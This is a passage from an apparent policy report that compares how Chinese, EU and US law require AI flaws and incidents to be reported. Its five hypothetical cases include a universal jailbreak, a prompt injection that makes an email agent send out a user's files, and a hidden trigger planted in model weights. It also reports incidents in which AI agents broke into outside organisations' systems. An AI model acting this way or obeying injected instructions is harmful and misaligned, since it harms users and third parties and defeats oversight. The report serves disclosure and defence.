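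The ban on tools is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. Cary and Del Rosso read it as forbidding proof-of-concept code, which researchers publish to demonstrate a flaw and which attackers can reuse. The text of a universal jailbreak may not count as a program or tool, but it also demonstrates a flaw and can be reused by attackers. A researcher in China would be safer publishing the type of jailbreak and its success rate without its text.

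### Telling people abroad

Finders may not give unpublished vulnerability information to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. The Chinese word for "overseas", *jingwai*, is broader than "foreign". It also covers Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, as a translator's note explains in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation of the amended law from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

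A researcher in Shanghai who finds a prompt injection flaw in an American email agent may tell the company that makes it, but may not tell CERT/CC, the UK's AI Security Institute or a co-author in Hong Kong until the flaw is public. The rule therefore keeps finders from getting a foreign coordinator's help with flaws that affect many developers, which is when they need it most.

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may tell each foreign developer about its own product. However, a message that also lists the other affected models would give the developer unpublished information about products it doesn't provide. Separate messages, each limited to the recipient's model, appear to comply, though the text does not address this situation. A developer who receives such a message would not learn that its competitors have the same problem.

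It is also unclear whether the limit binds a Chinese developer that wants to warn foreign companies about a flaw in its own model. The limit appears in an article addressed to those who discover or collect vulnerabilities, and a developer with its own testing team does that. The developer could argue that the article was meant for outsiders, but few company lawyers would advise relying on that argument. Article 7 does allow some warnings abroad, because it requires a provider to tell the supplier of a faulty component, wherever that supplier is. A Chinese company that built its agent on a foreign developer's model would therefore have to tell that developer about a fault in the model.

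Bug bounties run through foreign platforms are another grey area. The rules require platforms to register with MIIT, but the duty to report flaws to it within two days falls on product providers. Katie Moussouris described a broader duty in 2021, when she told The Record that Western platforms that complied with the rules would probably have to give MIIT every report from a Chinese researcher within two days, even reports about non-Chinese companies. A more immediate question for researchers is whether a platform that receives reports for a developer counts as the provider or as another overseas organisation. They can avoid this question by sending the report straight to the developer.

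### Whether an AI system is a network product

The RMSV do not define "network product" or "vulnerability", though they specify that network products include hardware and software. An agent that people install on their computers is software, so it almost certainly qualifies as a network product, as do the programs that connect agents to tools.

Model weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that do nothing until other software loads them. But developers usually release them with code and instructions, and users treat the whole package as software, so a court or ministry would probably do the same. The regulations do not exempt free products, so a laboratory that gives its weights away could be a provider with the same two-day reporting duty as a company that sells them.

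The RMSV's coverage is least clear for hosted models. MIIT's 2019 consultation draft covered providers of network products or services, as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) shows, but the final version mentions only products. The Cybersecurity Law treats products and services separately, so the change looks deliberate. It supports an argument that a chatbot on its developer's servers falls outside the RMSV. But people reach most chatbots through an app, which is software, and Chinese officials routinely call hosted chatbots AI products, so the rules may still cover them.

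MIIT has since weakened the argument for exclusion. On 12 December 2025 it launched a database for vulnerabilities in AI products, known as CAIVD, as part of the NVDB, which already had specialist databases for areas such as industrial control systems, mobile apps and connected vehicles. Article 7 requires providers to report to the NVDB, so the new database implies that MIIT regards at least some AI systems as network products. It doesn't follow that every AI product is one, or that every flaw in such a product is a vulnerability that its provider must report.

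### Whether a jailbreak counts

The best evidence of how Chinese officials classify AI flaws comes from CNCERT's 2025 public test. Testers found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177 (63%) were specific to large models and 104 were of kinds that also occur in ordinary software. The model-specific group included prompt injection and improper output, which a successful jailbreak produces.

So the organisers were willing to call something a vulnerability even if no data leaked and no server failed. Most Western security programmes use a narrower definition. But CNCERT was running a test, not interpreting the RMSV, and it had good reason to define vulnerabilities broadly because it wanted to learn all the ways the products could fail. The total also depends on whether the organisers counted, for example, twenty prompts that exploit the same weakness as one vulnerability or twenty.

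GB/T 28458, a voluntary national standard from 2020, defines a vulnerability as a defect or weak point, intentional or not, that could damage the security of a network product or service if exploited. A prompt injection that steals files clearly meets that definition. A jailbreak also exploits a weak point, but it is debatable whether it damages the chatbot's security or only defeats a rule about what the chatbot may say. A jailbreak that gives real help to attackers probably counts and one that produces rude jokes probably does not, but neither the RMSV nor the standard draws that line.

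A Chinese developer has little to gain by not reporting a jailbreak when it is unclear whether the rules treat it as a vulnerability. An unnecessary report wastes some time and causes some embarrassment, while failing to report a real vulnerability can bring a fine. A researcher has to be careful about publishing a jailbreak, because all the limits on publication apply if it is a vulnerability.

### The warning about Claude Code

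The NVDB also publishes warnings to users, and one of them uses the word "vulnerability" broadly. On 8 July 2026 it warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained "security backdoor vulnerabilities". eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* reports that the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which Anthropic had released between April and June. According to the NVDB, these versions could send users' location and identity information to remote servers without consent. It advised users to uninstall them or update to a newer version.

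Anthropic rejected the word "backdoor" and said the code was an anti-abuse measure to detect prohibited access, unauthorised resellers and attempts to copy Claude's capabilities. McCann (2026), in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*, reports that Anthropic called the code an experiment, and that newer versions remove or change the behaviour. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so many of the people the NVDB warned were probably among those the code was meant to detect.

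The two accounts differ mainly over what to call the software's behaviour. A company can collect identifying data to catch resellers and still fail to tell users about it. But "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a system, and the warning described software sending data out. If users were not told, "undisclosed tracking" would have been a more accurate charge.

Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law fits that charge well. It requires providers whose products or services collect user information to say so clearly and obtain consent, and it separately forbids them to install malicious programs. It lists no exception for anti-abuse purposes. It is less certain that Chinese law binds Anthropic here, because the company does not offer the product in China. But the NVDB did not need to resolve that question before advising Chinese users to remove the product.

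The episode also shows a weakness in defining flaws by the developer's intentions, as Cattell and colleagues do. Anthropic's code was apparently doing what Anthropic wanted, so by that definition it had no flaw. The Chinese standard counts weak points that somebody created on purpose as flaws too. This protects users better against a dishonest developer, but it also makes it easier for a government to call a rival country's product dangerous.

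### The Cybersecurity Law and duties to report incidents

The RMSV are subordinate to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017. China first amended the law in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical norms for AI, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not create a duty to report AI flaws.

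The older duty in Article 24 matters more for hosted models. Providers of network products and services must act immediately when they discover a security defect, vulnerability or other risk, tell users promptly, and report to the authorities as the relevant regulations require. Because the article covers services, a chatbot developer must report even if it has no network product. The RMSV's two-day deadline might not apply to that developer, and Article 24 sets no deadline for reporting.

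The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, close part of that gap. They require organisations that process data to report a vulnerability in their products or services within 24 hours if it endangers national security or the public interest. This includes AI developers that store users' conversations. Such a developer would probably have to report a flaw that exposed a government agency's conversations, and might have to report a jailbreak that gave usable instructions for a weapon.

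The amendments also raised penalties, with a maximum fine of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for a network operator whose failure to protect its systems has exceptionally serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Ordinary cases still bring much smaller fines. Intrinsec describes a supermarket chain in Nanchang that was fined 50,000 yuan in 2024 after intruders took over its systems and used them to attack others, with a further 10,000 yuan for the person in charge of its network. CISTEC's *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese export-control centre, notes that the law now also applies to more conduct outside China.

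Incidents have their own deadlines. Article 27 requires network operators to report events that endanger cybersecurity. Under the CAC's incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report and most other companies have four. The measures apply only to incidents above a certain size, for example a leak of more than a million people's personal data or direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. They cover harm from human error and software faults as well as from attacks, so an AI agent could cause a reportable incident without any attacker.

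Two other laws have no such threshold. The Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation that leaks personal data to notify the authorities, and normally the people affected, even if the leak affects only a few people. The 2023 measures on generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. The measures set no fixed deadline. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, where "illegal content" includes political material that would be lawful elsewhere.

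### Applying the rules to the five cases

Case D, the ordinary code bug in software that connects agents to tools, is the only case that the RMSV settle almost completely. The software is a network product and the missing check is a vulnerability. A provider in China must report to MIIT within two days, fix the bug, and tell users to update. The finder has no duty to report but must wait for the fix before publishing.

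In case B, hidden instructions make an email agent send out a user's files. This is a vulnerability under any of the definitions above. If people install the agent, the provider has two days to report the flaw. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the two-day deadline applies only by inference, but Article 24 still requires a report. If the provider built the agent on another company's model and the fault lies partly in that model, the provider must tell the model's developer at once. If the finder took only made-up files, the rules require nothing more. If a stranger has already used the method on a real customer, the provider must also follow the rules on leaked personal data, although one customer's files would normally be far below the threshold for the four-hour incident report.

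Case A, the universal jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, is the most uncertain. The RMSV apply only if a hosted chatbot is a network product and a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and their text settles neither point. The 2023 measures are clearer. If the jailbreak makes a public chatbot produce illegal content, the provider must correct the model and tell the authorities. A prudent developer would also report to MIIT within two days. The finder should assume that the limits in Article 9 apply, tell each affected developer separately, and keep the jailbreak text private.

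For case C, the hidden trigger in downloadable weights, the duty to report applies only if weights count as software, which is a fairly safe inference. If the trigger makes a coding model write insecure programs, it is a vulnerability whether an outsider or the developer planted it. A developer that planted it may also have broken the ban on malicious programs. The duty to tell users is harder to meet because the developer rarely knows who has downloaded the weights. A public notice may be the only practical way to reach them. Companies that built products on the weights are also providers, so each would have its own two-day deadline once it learned of the trigger.

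In case E, an agent breaks into another company's system while carrying out a legitimate task. The RMSV cover the vulnerability it used. Article 8 requires the victim to repair its system, and if the vulnerability is in a commercial product, that product's provider must report it to MIIT once it finds out. The victim may also have to report an incident within hours. The regulations are a poor fit for the agent's behaviour, because nobody exploited a vulnerability in the agent. Its developer could plausibly conclude that it doesn't have to report the agent to MIIT, although the break-in could be investigated under China's criminal law on intrusion.

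The agent's developer knows about the vulnerability in the victim's system, which puts it in the position of a finder. The regulations encourage it to tell the provider of the vulnerable product. If the developer is Chinese, it is not allowed to give the unpublished details to a foreign government or a foreign AI company, even to explain what its agent did. It could still describe the agent's behaviour without identifying the vulnerability, because the restriction applies to vulnerabilities in network products. This is probably the most it can safely share abroad before the vulnerability is fixed.

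## Reporting under EU law

In the European Union, a developer usually has no duty to tell the authorities about a flaw until an attacker has used it or it has caused serious harm. The main duties come from two laws passed in 2024. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires makers of hardware and software to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by the harm that results.

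### What manufacturers must report under the CRA

Most of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products that were already on the market. The duty falls on the manufacturer, meaning whoever markets the product under its own name.

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is *actively exploited* if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. According to the preamble, manufacturers should not have to report vulnerabilities discovered through good-faith testing. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, would not have triggered a report, because Microsoft saw no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

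Attackers do exploit AI software. In July 2026 CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a widely used tool for building applications on language models, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to *Policy Pulse*. Under the CRA, a manufacturer that already knew of such attacks before 11 September does not have to report them. A manufacturer that knew of the flaw before then but learned of the attacks only afterwards must report them.

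An incident is *severe* if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions, or if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's network. The preamble describes incidents that affect how a manufacturer develops or maintains its product, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates. But the definition does not require an attacker. The manufacturer's first report must state whether it suspects unlawful or malicious acts, which suggests that some severe incidents do not involve them.

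The deadlines are as follows:

| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

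The early warning can be very short. The 72-hour notification adds general information about the product, the exploit, and what users can do to protect themselves. The final report on a vulnerability describes its severity, the fix, and any attacker the manufacturer has identified.

The 14-day deadline suits flaws that a manufacturer can patch. A filter that blocks one version of a prompt injection attack probably counts as a mitigation, so the final report could be due while the underlying weakness remains. If the manufacturer has no mitigation, the final report is never due, although the authorities can ask for progress reports.

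A manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it reasonable certainty, according to the Commission guidance that Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises. A developer that receives a vague complaint about stolen files can therefore check its records before the 24-hour reporting period begins. Delaying the assessment is risky, because the guidance is not binding and a court could take a stricter view.

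The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the problem and how to protect themselves. If it is too slow, the authorities may tell them instead. A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the article on fines applies only from December 2027, so a manufacturer that misses a deadline before then will probably not be fined.

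### Who receives the reports

A manufacturer files one report, which goes simultaneously to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team is normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its decisions about product security. If a developer makes those decisions in California, it should use the team in the EU country where it has the most employees. A developer with no EU office uses the team in the country where its representative, importer or distributor is located or, if it has none of these, the EU country where it has the most users.

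The team that receives the report must pass it without delay to its counterparts wherever the product is available. It also gives national market regulators the information they need to enforce the law.

The team may delay passing the report on in exceptional circumstances, for example if a fix is about to arrive or a coordinated disclosure between the finder and manufacturer is under way. It must tell ENISA about any delay immediately and explain when it expects to share the report. The Commission adopted more detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* web page.

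A narrower exception keeps most of the details from ENISA too. A manufacturer can invoke it in the 72-hour notification on any of three grounds: attackers appear to have exploited the flaw in only one member state, sharing the details would harm that state's essential interests, or sharing them would create an imminent and serious security risk. ENISA then learns what the product is and the general nature of the exploit. If this information suggests a danger to the whole EU market, ENISA can recommend, but not order, that the national team share the full report.

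ENISA opened the reporting platform on 11 September as planned. Its *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, advises companies to register only when they have something to report, so that the national teams have fewer registrations to check. Registering takes a few minutes, and a representative can file up to 20 notifications before the national team has verified that they represent the company. Staff have to enter each report by hand because the platform has no interface for automated reporting. If staff choose the wrong national team, they may have to file again.

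The platform also does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Manufacturers therefore need their own records to show that they met the 24-hour deadline. Outsiders may have to wait some time to judge how well the system works, since ENISA's first trends report is not due until September 2028.

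### The danger of collecting unfixed flaws

The platform will hold reports of flaws that attackers are using and that manufacturers may not have fixed. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, warns that this makes the platform an extraordinary target. More than 50 security experts raised the same fear in an open letter in October 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the CRA. They also worried that governments would use the reports for spying and that early reporting would interfere with researchers' work with manufacturers.

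The final law addresses some of these objections. It doesn't require manufacturers to report flaws discovered in good faith, so the platform should hold far fewer unfixed flaws than a system like China's. In the early reports, manufacturers can describe the general nature of an exploit without supplying working attack code. ENISA must secure the platform, limit details of unfixed flaws to people who need them, and tell the Commission and the national teams about any breach. The rules on delay also let a national team keep a particularly dangerous report to itself until a fix is ready.

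Every exploited vulnerability on the platform is already known to at least one attacker, so a leak would do less harm than a leak of flaws no attacker has found. It could still turn an attack by one group into an attack by hundreds. The experts had also asked for an explicit ban on using reports for intelligence work, but the CRA's reporting articles don't contain one. The exception for a state's essential interests could make this worse. It can protect a sensitive investigation, but it can also leave defenders in other countries unaware of a flaw that one government knows about.

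### When an AI system is a product

The CRA applies to a "product with digital elements", meaning hardware or software that connects to a device or network, plus certain remote services it relies on. The Commission's July 2026 guidance explains how this definition applies to software in general but, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), leaves the relationship between the CRA and the AI Act for possible later guidance.

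Installed agents are the easiest to classify. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that software, including browser extensions, is a product if users obtain it and run it on their own devices. A coding agent that a programmer installs on a laptop clearly qualifies. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that, of the EU's product laws, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers agents most naturally. But the CRA deals with cybersecurity, not with every harm a product can cause. An agent can misinterpret an instruction and delete a user's photographs without anyone having attacked it.

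Chatbots that run on the developer's servers and are used only through a browser generally fall outside the CRA. If the developer also offers a phone app, the app is a product, and the servers that run the model probably count as part of it because the app does nothing useful without them. Two developers whose chatbots have the same flaw could therefore have different duties because one offers an app and the other has only a website. The largest developers have apps, so the exclusion mainly benefits smaller ones.

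A developer that offers only cloud services may still have to report incidents under the NIS2 directive, which covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies. These companies have 24 hours to give an early warning about a significant incident and 72 hours to submit a fuller notification.

Remote services are part of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without them and the manufacturer designed them or took responsibility for their design. Many AI products fail the design condition because they rely on another company's model. Suppose a small company sells a desktop email agent. The model service is part of the product if the company built the model and runs it on its own servers, but probably not if the company rents access to a large developer's model. Either way, if an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent to steal files, the company must report it,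 because the agent itself is a product.

According to Addleshaw Goddard, under the guidance a manufacturer similarly has to report a flaw in another supplier's component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Otherwise, the manufacturer must deal with the flaw and tell whoever maintains the component, unless the maintainer already knows. The CRA's duty to tell the maintainer starts in December 2027.

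**Free open-weight models** are the hardest to classify, partly because it is unclear whether weights are software. The CRA defines software as computer code. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) described code as instructions written in a programming language or in the binary form that a processor executes. Weights fit this description poorly, but they are easier to call software when the developer releases them with code, as is also the case under China's rules.

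The release must also be commercial. Orrick says that free open-source software normally falls outside the manufacturer's duties, even if the same company sells an almost identical paid version. But free software can still be commercial if its developer uses it to make money from other services, or requires users to provide personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility. A university that posts a model's weights and earns nothing from them is probably exempt, but the exemption is much less certain for a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid hosting service.

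Some open-weight licences also restrict who may use the model or what they may use it for. Under the CRA, software is open source only if its licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it, so developers who release models under these licences may not be able to rely on the open-source rules. A company that puts free weights into a commercial product is the manufacturer of that product, whatever the legal status of the weights.

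### Reporting a flaw that nobody has exploited

Under the CRA, anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability, an incident or a near miss to ENISA or a national coordinator. The new reporting platform does not accept voluntary reports yet, so a finder has to contact a national coordinator, which each member state names under NIS2. Someone who reports voluntarily takes on no extra duties, but can still face prosecution for how they found the flaw if national law does not protect them.

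A NIS2 coordinator identifies and contacts the companies affected by a flaw, helps the person who found it, and negotiates a timetable for publishing it. It also manages flaws that affect several companies and works with coordinators in other countries if necessary. A coordinator could be very useful for a prompt injection that works on five companies' agents, since Longpre and colleagues found that finders usually have to notify each developer themselves. NIS2 also lets finders report anonymously, which only three of the 12 AI reporting systems in that survey allowed.

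The scheme covers flaws in services as well as products, so it can handle a cloud-only chatbot. But a coordinator cannot make a developer fix anything, and one that normally handles software bugs may not know what to do with a jailbreak. Coverage may also be uneven across the EU. The Commission has sued four countries for not fully adopting NIS2 and has asked the EU's top court to impose a lump sum and daily penalties on them.

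NIS2 also created the European vulnerability database, which ENISA opened in 2025. It lists publicly known vulnerabilities with their severity, the affected products, and any available fix. When a manufacturer has fixed a vulnerability that it reported under the CRA, ENISA adds it to the database if it is publicly known and the manufacturer agrees. Requiring agreement helps prevent premature publication, but it could also let a manufacturer keep an embarrassing flaw out of the database after the danger has passed. A flaw that becomes public another way can still be listed.

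### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which the leading developers' models exceed. These developers must report serious incidents, and possible ways of correcting them, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

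A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the CRA's definition of an exploited vulnerability, this definition does not require a malicious actor. Because harm must have occurred, a jailbreak that could help someone build a weapon is not a serious incident just because it exists.

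The Act gives no number of days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that developers can follow to show that they comply, supplies these deadlines for a first report:

| What happened | Deadline after learning that the model was involved |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
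| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. A developer that has not signed is still subject to the Act and has to work out for itself what "without undue delay" means.

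The five-day category is important for agents because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Developers that have signed the Code have agreed to report them, but others could argue that an intrusion is a serious incident only if it also caused one of the harms the Act lists.

Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, will have a separate duty to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Mayer Brown, 2026). The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the package appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for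 AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The incident duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it starts on the same dates.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used its new powers publicly in a dispute over agents that entered other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the story in October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had asked both companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In one incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office considered insufficient.

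Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and could open formal investigations that month. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the Act.

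Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that the companies' tests fall under its exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. On this reading, a developer would have no duty under the Act to report what an unreleased model did during a test, even if the model broke into another company's systems.

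The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents entered the systems of real organisations. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, which suggests a deliberate choice. According to Anthropic, it told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A company in that position can plausibly say that it never meant to test anything in the real world.

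The Commission has a better argument based on the duties of developers of the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. It would be odd to impose that duty and then exempt the tests in which such risks first appear. The exemption also offers little help to a developer whose model was already on the market when the incident happened.

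The outcome matters because developers test their strongest models before release, sometimes with safeguards removed. If the exemption applies, the AI Office will learn about accidents in those tests mainly when a company chooses to disclose them or a victim complains.

### Applying EU law to the five cases

| Case | If only a good-faith finder knows | If someone has exploited it or it has caused harm |
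|---|---|---|
| A: universal jailbreak of a hosted chatbot | No mandatory report | AI Act report if it leads to serious harm; CRA report doubtful |
| B: prompt injection that steals files | No mandatory report | CRA report if the agent is a product |
| C: hidden trigger in weights | Usually none, but possibly a CRA incident report if an outsider planted it | CRA report if the weights are part of a commercial product |
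| D: bug in agent-connecting software | No mandatory report | CRA report if the software is commercial |
| E: agent breaks into another system | Does not arise, because the break-in has happened | AI Act report if the model has systemic risk and the breach is serious; CRA report doubtful |

The difference from China is clearest in Case D, the ordinary code bug. A Chinese provider must report it to MIIT within two days of learning about it. An EU manufacturer must report it only once there is reliable evidence of an attack, and then within 24 hours. Volunteers who maintain the software and earn nothing from it do not have to report it even then. A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use may have to report from December 2027.

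In case B, where hidden instructions make an email agent send out a user's files, the developer does not have to report anything if a researcher steals only invented files from a test account. If the developer's records show that an attacker has used the method on a customer, the 24-hour reporting period starts once the developer is reasonably certain of this. The CRA covers an agent that people install, and probably a hosted one that they use through an app. It probably does not cover an agent that people use only through a browser, but the developer may have to report the loss of personal data under the EU's data protection law.

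Case C is an exception because the CRA may require a report before anyone has used the hidden trigger. If an outsider tampered with the training data of a commercial coding model, the attack affected how the manufacturer developed its product and could lead to malicious code on users' computers, which fits the definition of a severe incident. The case for a report is much weaker if the developer planted the trigger itself, because nobody attacked the development process. The CRA may not cover free weights at all.

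The gap in EU law is widest in case A, where a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on several leading chatbots and gives real help with cyberattacks. No developer has to tell an EU authority about it. The Code of Practice narrows the gap slightly by requiring developers that have signed it to update the safety report they give the AI Office if something seriously undermines their argument that a model's risks are acceptable. A powerful universal jailbreak could do that, but the developer decides whether it has.

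If criminals then use the jailbreak to write attack software, the CRA's preamble could support an argument that the jailbreak must be reported. It describes an exploited vulnerability as one where a malicious actor uses a flaw in a product to cause a security breach affecting the product's users or anyone else, which could include the victim of the attack software. However, the breach would be in the victim's system, and the jailbreak would only have helped the attacker prepare. A regulator would probably want a closer connection between the flaw and the breach, so a duty to report is more likely to arise under the AI Act, and only if the attack causes serious harm.

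There is a good reason for this gap. If developers had to report every jailbreak, the authorities would receive thousands of trivial ones and hold many dangerous ones that nobody had fixed. But the gap also means that no EU body can see how many serious jailbreaks exist or which models share them. A developer or finder who thinks the authorities should know about a jailbreak can report it voluntarily to a NIS2 coordinator, preferably without including its text.

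In case E, where the agent breaks into another company's system, the CRA fits poorly because no malicious actor exploited the agent. The maker of the product that the agent broke into may also have no duty to report. The agent exploited the product's vulnerability without the owner's permission, but it is doubtful whether an AI agent carrying out a legitimate task is a "malicious actor". The maker should consider reporting anyway, because attackers may find the same vulnerability. The agent's developer has a clearer duty if it has signed the Code and its model has systemic risk. The Code gives it five days to report a serious breach. If the break-in happened while the developer was testing an unreleased model, that duty depends on how the dispute over the research exemption is resolved.

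## Reporting in the United States

A US developer that discovers a flaw nobody has exploited usually has no legal duty to tell any government about it. Most federal reporting duties depend on what a company does or whom it sells to, and begin only after an incident. California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for developers of the most powerful models, but few events are serious enough to trigger them. The federal government can still take drastic action over a flaw it hears about from someone else, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

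### Flaws that nobody has exploited

Congress has mostly written security rules for particular sectors, such as banking and health care, and those rules typically require a company to notify someone after it loses data. Congress has never passed a general security law for digital products, as the EU did with the CRA, and no federal law resembles China's requirement to report flaws to MIIT within two days. One argument against mandatory reporting is that the government would hold a large collection of unfixed flaws that someone could steal. Without it, however, no federal agency can count the serious jailbreaks in leading models or check how quickly developers fix them.

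Voluntary services fill part of the gap. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes reports from finders, contacts the vendor and coordinates publication. It also funds CERT/CC, which is better placed to handle a flaw that affects many vendors. If a vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish 45 days after first trying to contact it. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the report, even if there is no patch. Neither can order a developer to fix anything. Longpre and colleagues designed a reporting form, released in July 2026 as FLARE-AI, that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it but point out that it depends on developers choosing to take part.

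The government also learns about some flaws by testing models itself. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Policy Pulse* reports that the tests take place in classified settings, with some or all of a model's safeguards removed. Officials learn a lot from these tests about what a model can do, but less about how well its public safeguards work. By late July CAISI had lost its third director in six months, and the White House had left it out of Gold Eagle, a new initiative to coordinate AI safety, according to *Policy Pulse*.

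A June 2026 executive order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the finding and fixing of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, warned that the clearinghouse could hold meetings but stall when the hard work began. Her worry seems reasonable, because AI tools already find flaws faster than people can fix them, and a new place to send reports does not supply more engineers to fix the flaws.

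### Agencies, contractors and listed companies

Federal civilian agencies have the strictest duties. A 2020 CISA directive requires each agency to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so someone who gets an agency's chatbot to reveal private records has somewhere to report it. If a report describes a previously unknown flaw in commercial software that other organisations probably use, the agency must pass it to CISA immediately. The United States rarely requires anyone to report an unexploited flaw, and this duty applies to the agency as a customer, not to the software's developer.

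Defence contractors have 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects the military information they hold. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that similar rules for contractors across the government, with the same deadline, are nearly finished. They cover "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. An AI company whose model processes such documents for an agency would have to report a breach that exposed them, but not a jailbreak that made the model write malware for an ordinary user.

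Publicly traded companies must also tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule requires a company to report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and to make that decision without unreasonable delay. The company can leave out technical details that would make its response harder. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's network may not have to report the break-in under this rule.

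Every state requires companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal data. These laws apply to AI companies as they do to other companies, whether the attacker used a stolen password or a prompt injection.

### Two unsettled federal laws

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, will create a much broader federal reporting duty once CISA finishes the rule that puts it into effect. Covered companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. It sent that version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until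 the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

It is unclear how many AI developers the rule will cover. The 2024 proposal applied to most companies above a certain size in 16 critical sectors, including information technology, so it probably would have covered the leading developers. Many commenters asked for a narrower rule. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the final text is not public and lists which companies and incidents the rule will cover among the issues to watch. Even a broad rule would not require anyone to report a jailbreak that has caused no incident.

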